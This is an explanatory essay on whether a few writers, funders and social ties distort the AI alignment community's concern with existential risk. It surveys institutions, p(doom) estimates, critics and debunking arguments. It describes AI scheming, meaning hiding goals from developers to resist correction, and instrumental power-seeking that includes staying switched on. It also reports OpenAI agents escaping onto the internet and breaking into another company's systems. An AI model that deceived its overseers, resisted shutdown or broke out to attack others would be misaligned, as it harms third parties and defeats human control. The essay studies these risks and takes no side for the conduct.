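# Is the AI alignment community's focus on existential risk distorted by a few influential voices?

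## Who makes up the alignment community, and who are its best-known voices?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend or, more ambitiously, what is good. Part of it deals with ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users. But many people joined the field because they feared that a future AI system, far more capable than any person, could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

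The alignment community consists of the researchers, funders and forum writers who work on alignment mainly because of severe risks from advanced AI. It doesn't include everyone who makes AI safer. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests because customers want it to may do the same work without being part of the community. Critics, including some alignment researchers, argue that the community's fear of existential risk owes too much to a few writers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Defenders reply that other people have checked the arguments or reached the same conclusion on their own.

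People in the alignment community often express their worry as a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The encyclopedia entry *P(doom)* says the term began as an inside joke among AI researchers and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Nobody can measure it, and speakers mean different things by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A p(doom) is therefore not very informative unless the speaker specifies the event and a date.

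### The basic argument

Versions of the case for concern differ in detail, but most of them run through five steps.

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and they may succeed. If such systems can also do AI research, each generation could help to build the next, and progress could become very fast.
2. Developers do not write an AI system's goals down line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they understand the result poorly; Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think this closer to alchemy than to science, as Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reported. A system that comes out of this process may have goals other than the intended ones and still behave well in tests.
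3. Some things are useful for almost any goal: staying switched on, money, computing power, freedom from interference. A system with a long-range goal therefore has a reason to seek power even if nobody wanted it to. Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It bears people no malice, but it has a use for the materials they live on.
4. Such a system would be difficult to correct. If it can foresee that its developers would change its goals, it has a reason to hide them until it is strong enough to resist. Researchers call this scheming: the system pretends to share its developers' aims in order to pursue other aims later.
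5. If the system's goals and human interests then collide, the more capable side wins. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on the site of the bookseller Schweitzer Online, has it that the contest "wouldn't even be close".

This argument is about future systems. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People who accept all five advances can still disagree about how sudden the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, would be. A gradual takeoff would leave time to notice and fix mistakes, but a sudden one might not.

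### Forums, institutes and companies

The community's oldest surviving meeting place is LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for self-described rationalists who want to reason better. The AI Alignment Forum is its smaller, more selective offshoot. New members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and a job in alignment is not enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field built its own institutions outside academia. Many researchers post results on these sites before, or instead of, submitting them to a journal or conference.

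The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is based in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it worked on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of what it means to have goals and make decisions. It has since turned to public advocacy.

Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, supplied much of the alignment community's money and many of its recruits. The movement's members try to do as much good as they can with a given sum. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming, and it now ranks AI among its top concerns. Its best-known funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Alignment funders and researchers also have close social ties.

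Most of the other institutions are younger. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ alignment researchers while building the systems they worry about. Universities also have research groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and smaller teams at MIT, New York University and Peking University. Independent evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and signs of bad intentions. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded and runs, as she told the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Apollo Research in London and the British government's AI Security Institute do similar work. Newcomers often enter the field through a training fellowship. Garg surveyed the projects offered by four of these fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

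The most recent headcount of the whole community is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated its full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 |

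These figures are rough and probably low. McAleese called each estimate an intuitive guess, and some readers were surprised that he put only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One of them noticed that he had also revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current numbers might really be 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. The count also does not exactly match the alignment community. It includes organisations such as the AI Now Institute and the European AI Office, many of whose staff work on other harms, and it misses people who do alignment research for part of their week.

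Even the higher figure is small compared with the AI industry. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. CSET counted individual employee profiles rather than the staff of selected organisations, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

### The people

**Eliezer Yudkowsky** is a writer and AI theorist whose essays formed the core of early LessWrong. He also drew readers to the subject with a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The New York Times reported in 2025, in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, that he told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter.

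**Nate Soares** is MIRI's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. He argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that the warning signs already call for immediate action.

**Nick Bostrom** is a philosopher who introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper and directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He laid out the case for concern at length for a general audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

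**Paul Christiano** led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the foundation's announcement.

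**Stuart Russell** is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

**Geoffrey Hinton** did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

**Yoshua Bengio**, of the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He too began warning about AI's risks in 2023, and he has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer kinds of AI.

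Russell, Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream computer science, so they could count as members of the alignment community or as outside supporters, depending on how the community is defined.

All seven take the danger seriously, but estimates from people in and around the field differ widely. The range is clearer when each estimate is listed with the event and date. Christiano's and Leike's estimates come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Hinton's and Hubinger's appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes a post in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave his.

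| Who | Event | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI kills the person he is talking to | No date | 99.5% | The New York Times |
| Christiano (2023) | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano (2023) | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Same | 46% | If Anyone Builds It |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic (2023) | "Doom", without a definition | No date | 10–90% | If Anyone Builds It |
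| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | No date | 10–20% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Shlegeris (2026) | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | "Maybe 20%" | Wennerberg |

Christiano's estimates depend heavily on the event: in the same year, he put the chance of mass death at 20% and the chance of a ruined future at 46%. Shlegeris and Hinton both mention 20%, but Shlegeris's event is much broader than extinction and his deadline is a year away. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

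Some of the spread in these estimates comes from multiplying the chances of the argument's five steps. To use made-up figures, if someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the overall chance is about 33%. At 60% a step it is about 8%, and at 99% it is about 95%. So two people can agree that every step is more likely than not and still reach very different estimates. Some estimates also include disasters that people cause with AI, such as an engineered pandemic, which the five steps leave out.

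### From 2000 to late 2026

Yudkowsky founded his institute to hasten superhuman AI, but changed course within a few years as he came to think that such a system would be lethal by default. Through the 2000s, only a few philosophers, futurists and bloggers took up the subject. *Superintelligence* brought it to a much wider readership in 2014. OpenAI started the following year with safety as part of its stated purpose, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

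MIRI had become more pessimistic by then. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the later book, opens with that post.

ChatGPT came out that November, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Elon Musk and many others then signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of more powerful models. Yudkowsky went further, writing in *TIME* that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). Later that year the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", as a reporter recalled in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances,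 doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Public interest then faded. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people began to use AI for work, school and birthday parties.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on a summer when AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and broke into another company's systems.

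The subject reached the general public that same month, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios reported that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Within days, chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Christiano, who was appointed to OpenAI's board the same week, said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

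In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company would arrive in 2027. Wennerberg, who wrote about the forecast the next day, had recently asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with campaigners against human extinction. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms.

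## What exactly is the charge, and what would make it true?

Marx thinks talk of an AI apocalypse helps companies sell their products, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks it hurts the industry. Both consider the fear of extinction overblown, as do many others, including some people who work on alignment. These critics accuse the alignment community of quite different things, and evidence for one accusation may not support another.

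### Who makes the charge

The mildest critics accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe but think the community's estimates are too high. The forecaster Nuño Sempere considers the risk important but distrusts estimates that put it close to certain. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thinks that people give Yudkowsky's judgement too much weight. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has attacked some of the field's founding arguments, and so has Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work.

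A LessWrong writer who goes by the name 1a3orn made a broader complaint, in a comment on why machine-learning engineers ignore arguments for a high p(doom). *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, a question that another user posted in response, quotes the comment. Seen from a distance, 1a3orn wrote, the field has these features:

- Its members have disagreed about basic matters for a long time.
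- Many of its theories have produced no concrete predictions that differ from standard expectations, although people have tried to derive some.
- It will carry on however well anyone criticises a single part of it.

1a3orn thought an engineer could reasonably decline to engage with such a field. 1a3orn took the list as evidence that something was "epistemically off", but acknowledged that the evidence might be misleading.

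Some items on the list are more damaging than others. Lasting disagreement about basics is normal in a young science, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is copying Yudkowsky. The lack of distinctive predictions is more serious, because events cannot support a theory that is compatible with all of them. A theory can reasonably survive criticism when many separate lines of evidence support it, which is why evolutionary biology would survive the loss of any single fossil. But the usual case for AI risk is a chain of five steps, so a good objection to one step should lower the final estimate. If people's estimates never move, something is wrong. None of this depends on a few influential people, however, since a field with no leaders could have every feature on the list.

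Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at Bismarck Analysis, criticizes the movement's actions more harshly than its beliefs. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he lists the premises behind the fear of AI, including that superintelligence is practical to build, that it would be nearly all-powerful compared with people, and that it would be hostile by default. He rates them from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", and he thinks the arguments are strong enough to justify technical research.

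Landau-Taylor's main objection to the beliefs themselves is about timing. He argues that forecasts of superintelligence within five or ten years rest on the "loose vibes and intuitions" of technologists who already agree with the forecasters. He doesn't blame Yudkowsky for this. The leading thinkers, he says, claim only that the end might come soon, and their followers turn this into confident dates, much as early Christians expected the Second Coming in their own lifetimes although the Apostles had been careful not to promise it. He concedes that such patterns don't directly bear on whether a prophecy is true.

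Most of Landau-Taylor's essay is about strategy. He argues that the movement spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, and so inspired the companies it now fears. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and effective altruist leaders helped AI companies recruit. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of the movement's leaders in 2013 whether their awareness campaign might speed up AI research. Both already knew the argument and found it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. He expects lobbying to backfire in the same way, because a government convinced of AI's importance will develop it for its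 military.

He also sees no point in buying time, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and may handle the technology less well in ten years than they would now. One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, agreed with parts of the essay but not with this, arguing that a dangerous technology would probably do a lot of visible damage before it killed everyone, and that slower development would leave more time to respond. Alignment research can also make progress under an incompetent government. The history is the stronger part of the essay, but it gives no reason to think the fear of AI is mistaken. The movement may have sped up AI, which would be a much graver failure if AI really is dangerous.

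Critics in business and politics go further and dismiss the danger. Huang's remarks grew sharper during 2026. On the *No Priors* podcast in January, he complained that "very well-respected people" had painted a "doomer narrative", according to Windows Central, though he granted that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reported his further complaint that when 90% of the messaging is pessimistic, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. By May he was calling it "ridiculous" to frighten people with an existential threat and blaming chief executives with a "God complex", according to Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, although he still favoured guard rails. In July he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense". In September he suggested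 that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

On 14 September, President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover that destroys humanity as a "HOAX" in a social media post (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were already calling the panic manufactured. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

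Huang and Trump give incompatible accounts of why AI executives ask for regulation. Huang said on the podcast that such executives were "advocating for themselves", according to Slashdot, and warned of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If Trump is right that the regulation would bankrupt them, the executives are speaking against their own interests, which is usually a reason to think people mean what they say.

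### What defenders answer

Defenders deny that the fear is a sales pitch. In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In a passage that OPB quoted, he added that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. One would expect a marketing campaign to do the opposite. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it could still be mistaken. The signatures are also not independent judgements, since the signatories work in the same industry and many have probably heard the same arguments.

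Defenders also deny that the worry belongs to a few writers. Hinton and Bengio had long careers in mainstream AI research before they took up the subject. Semafor reported an MIT survey of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. But the survey's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which a very bad cyberattack could cause. The result is evidence of broad concern about severe harm, but it can't support any particular estimate of extinction risk.

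Defenders point to both arguments and recent events as evidence that the danger is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that July and "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". ABC News reported that he worried a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025 that there was no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon. That claim is weaker now, because AI that helps to build its successors is such a reason, even if it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive.

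Finally, defenders can ask where the sceptics' views come from. Axios pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows quickly and governments leave it alone. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he explained specifically why people should be less afraid.

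### Influence, error and focus

The charge becomes easier to assess when split into claims that can be true or false separately.

- Influence: a few people caused the community's beliefs.
- Error: the beliefs go beyond what the evidence supports.
- Focus: the community puts its effort in the wrong place as a result.

| Critic | Influence | Error | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic insiders | Some blame deference to Yudkowsky | Estimates are too high | The risk still deserves work |
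| 1a3orn | Not part of the complaint | The field shows signs of poor reasoning | Not part of the complaint |
| Landau-Taylor | Yudkowsky fathered the movement | Short timelines have no solid basis | Campaigns sped up AI; better institutions would help more |
| Huang | Respected people spread the story | "Complete nonsense" | Fear scares off useful investment |
| Trump and Sacks | An organised campaign spread the story | A hoax | Restrictions would help China |

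The full charge of distortion is that a few people's influence caused an error, and that the error caused the bad focus. Many objections to AI risk don't depend on that claim. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts them under five headings: superintelligence isn't coming, it could not take over, it would not want to, people will solve the problem in time, or a takeover would be a good thing. Suspicions about the believers, such as that researchers want funding or that people have a psychological need for an apocalypse, are a small part of the first heading. Someone could reject the whole case for AI risk on technical grounds and still think that Yudkowsky and his readers had reasoned honestly.

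Influence is the easiest of the claims to establish, but it proves very little on its own. Charles Darwin has shaped biology far more than Yudkowsky or Bostrom has shaped AI research. Nobody counts this against evolution, because later biologists had ways to check whether Darwin was right and used them. They also replaced his mistaken theory of inheritance, in which particles from all over the body collected in the reproductive cells and carried traits, with genetics. Critics of the alignment community therefore also need to show that it would have kept its founders' mistakes.

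People could also overestimate the danger without a few influential voices causing it. Huang remarked that many people in his industry grew up on science fiction. If they had all picked up the same story from films, thousands of them might make this mistake without ever having heard of Yudkowsky.

Mistaken beliefs about the risk don't automatically lead to bad focus. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of existential catastrophe and the community believes 20%. Its members would be overestimating the risk tenfold, yet 1,100 full-time workers (McAleese's figure) might still be too few for a 2% chance of catastrophe. A community with the right estimate could also waste its money on useless research.

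### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. A formula that came to a chemist in a dream may still be right.

Origins do matter sometimes, though. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, drawing on the philosopher Guy Kahane, gives the standard form of an argument that discredits a belief by explaining it:

1. The process that explains our belief does not track the truth: it would lead us to the belief whether or not it was true.
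2. If we learn that we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, we should abandon it.
3. So we should abandon the belief.

The example is a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learns they are infected should stop trusting that belief, although sunlight might still be dangerous.

For AI risk, most of the difficulty is in the first line, which requires a critic to show that the community would fear extinction even if the danger were small. Showing that Yudkowsky feared it early isn't enough, because he may have noticed a real danger. Schechter argues in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* that an origin discredits a belief by giving us reason to think that nothing satisfactorily explains how the belief could have turned out right. If people fear AI because they have checked an argument, the checking explains how they could be right. If they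 fear it because their friends do, that explanation is available only if someone earlier in the chain checked the argument.

Beliefs rarely have a clear-cut cause. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction separates statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on facts about the world. Cohen found the pattern disturbing, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound. An alignment researcher is in much the same position if they joined the field after reading LessWrong and meet equally able engineers who read other things and aren't worried.

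Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), argued that such discoveries are troubling only because they point to something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry that intelligent people at Harvard think otherwise, but the accident of his own education gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), disagrees. She argues that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, people who found out would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody dissented. If she is right, even complete agreement about AI risk would be poor evidence if it came about in a bad way.

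Her own proposal starts from a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the subjects to read the data that way, but they can't say which half you were in. Replying that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the unprimed half, would assume what is in doubt. The experimenters might also have been primed, but they have no particular reason to think so. You have a 50% chance of having been primed, so you should become less confident.

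Vavova concludes from this that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, provided that reason is independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that you must revise any belief unless you have independent reason to think yourself reliable, because that rule leads towards doubting everything. Under her rule, Cohen should worry if he thinks Oxford and Harvard are equally good, since one of them must have led its students to a mistaken view. He could relax if he had reason to believe that Harvard's students were more prone to what she calls a guru effect, in which a charismatic teacher sways students irrationally.

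Some critics allege something close to a guru effect around Yudkowsky. Under the rule, alignment researchers can't dismiss these critics by assuming the risk is real, and critics can't call the community unreliable by assuming the risk is absurd. A poor forecasting record on other questions would be an independent reason for lower confidence, and so would evidence that people who voice doubts lose jobs or friends. If researchers had tested their leaders' ideas and rejected some, there would be less reason to worry. An Nvidia employee who is sure that AI is harmless should ask the same sort of questions, perhaps starting with whether the company's share price affects their judgment.

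Often the answer will be unclear. Yarandi discusses "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, where learning the origin of a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that people then have a reason to try to settle the worry, such as by looking at the question again.

### Two readers of the same essay

Suppose Ruth and Daniel read the same essay on AI risk, and both raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe this century from 2% to 20%. Ruth can reconstruct the argument. She gives its five steps probabilities of 90%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps hold, and these multiply to about 20%. She trusts the last step least, and she has looked up experiments that the essay didn't mention. Daniel remembers that the essay was brilliant and that its author seemed to have thought of everything.

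They then learn that the author has made several confident predictions about other technologies, most of which failed. Daniel's new estimate rested entirely on the author's judgement, so he should go most of the way back to 2%. A bad forecaster can still write a sound argument, so Ruth should lower her estimate only a little, to allow for the facts she took on trust and any awkward ones the author may have left out.

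Suppose instead that new experiments show that AI systems are much easier to correct than the essay assumed. Ruth halves her figure for the fourth step, from 80% to 40%, and her total falls to about 10%. Daniel has no step to change, so he will probably stay at 20% until the author writes another essay.

Daniel isn't being foolish. Most people trust their doctors in the same way, and Daniel's trust would be sensible if the author had a good record. But his opinion adds nothing to the author's, so a survey that included both of them would count one judgement twice.

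Ruth isn't entirely safe from the charge either. The primed subjects in Vavova's experiment could also have pointed to the data and explained why it convinced them, because the priming had changed how they read it. Someone who can recite an argument with its usual objections and replies may only have learned it well. The experiments Ruth looked up herself are a better check, because the essay's author didn't choose them.

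## How much influence do a few people and funders have?

Researchers and journalists have traced where the alignment community's ideas, money and friendships come from, but nobody has counted how many of its members took up their views the way Daniel did and how many are like Ruth.

### Ideas and recruits

Yudkowsky and Bostrom shaped how people talk about AI risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with most of the early influential articles. Researchers and policymakers still use terms that the two institutes promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off).

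The two institutes also influenced each other. Bostrom had talked with MIRI members on mailing lists for more than a decade before *Superintelligence* came out, and according to Campos and Schiff, the book drew largely on ideas from members of both institutes. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments are therefore closer to a single case than to two independent ones.

Transformer reported that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field. The article gives no count, and researchers who came in through Yudkowsky may have since changed their minds about a great deal. Newcomers also have more ways into the field than they used to. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and computer science students now ask to work on safety.

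*From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and how votes from well-regarded users count for more. This filtering keeps out a lot of poor material, but it also gives established members extra influence over which new arguments people notice.

### An outside study of the community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined how these ideas spread. Ahmed had known the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where it was close-knit but not mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding it heavily, and Ahmed wanted to see what effect the money would have (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

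The qualitative study treats the community as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the researchers worked together, lists the four areas they analysed: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by forum members. The researchers conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They expect this community to keep shaping the debate about AI because its members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

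That is a plausible account of how the belief spreads, but it would fit a true belief as well as a false one. Climate scientists also train students, publish forecasts and mostly hire people who accept that the planet is warming. The study leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers by design, so it can't show whether the alignment community is unusually closed. It also doesn't measure how much anyone's estimate of the risk would change if the forums and grants disappeared. Ahmed also had a view on the underlying question, telling Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to "manufactured urgency". Someone more sympathetic might have noticed more of the disagreement on the same four sites.

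Ahmed made a more specific complaint about disclosure. Researchers who take tobacco money usually have to declare it. Asked whether the alignment community had a similar custom, Ahmed described forum posts in which people suggested leaving out a project's link to effective altruism, but didn't say how common this was. When the link is left out, an outsider can mistake two organisations with the same backer for independent ones.

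### Who pays

Bankman-Fried's money mattered less than it seemed to in 2022. His fund announced about $160 million and had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants by the time his exchange collapsed that November. These figures come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of grants and events from 2005 to June 2026. It records $763.6 million in individual grants, more than 80% of it from six sources.

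| Funder | Type | Grants recorded | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | $177 million | 23% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | $159 million | 21% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $144 million | 19% |
| ARIA, a British research agency | Government | $74 million | 10% |
| Future of Life Institute | Philanthropy | $39 million | 5% |
| Canada's AI safety institute | Government | $36.5 million | 5% |
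| All others | Mixed | $134 million | 18% |

Until about 2020, nearly all the money came from philanthropy, above all from Coefficient Giving, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up. Governments began funding the field heavily in 2023. The eight government bodies in the dataset now account for about $339 million, or 44% of the total.

The table probably understates how much the field depends on Coefficient Giving. The funder's own annual totals add up to about $304.5 million, but they stop at 2024. Transformer counted more than $205 million from January 2024 onwards, though for the broader purpose of "navigating transformative AI". The British figure includes £100 million for a government taskforce, which a small nonprofit in Berkeley can't apply for as it would for a grant. The dataset also omits what AI companies pay their own safety staff.

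Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, a record, and planned to expand in 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Coefficient Giving*. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder describes part of its job as creating organisations that it thinks should exist, and it has been looking for founders, especially among staff at AI companies. A funder of this size can therefore decide which questions have an institute devoted to them. One of its teams plans specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while others hedge across longer timelines.

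Money isn't the only influence, though. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, received only about $1 million in the grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* could assign to a topic, yet papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. If he is right about Anthropic, a lab's example can influence what researchers study without a large grant programme.

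*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines the donors' side through interviews and documents. It describes effective altruists trying to reshape whole fields of expertise, often without credentials in them. Members of the movement disagreed about how philanthropy should work, with some hoping for radical breakthroughs from many independent projects and others for steady progress under expert management. This disagreement does not rule out a single large funder having influence, since it can fund people who disagree.

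### Friends, colleagues and reviewers

Much of the field lives in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings. According to Transformer, it is hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. METR, which tests those companies' models, has hired from them and from Coefficient Giving. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. That funding makes the article's criticism more credible if anything, but it also shows how widely Coefficient Giving's money is spread.

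Close ties have practical benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that considering a stranger for a job meant vetting an application, whereas he could just message someone he already knew. But the people who read an idea before publication may already share its assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

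Speed is a better excuse for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also post papers before review, and Transformer describes peer review in computer science as so poor that some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them.

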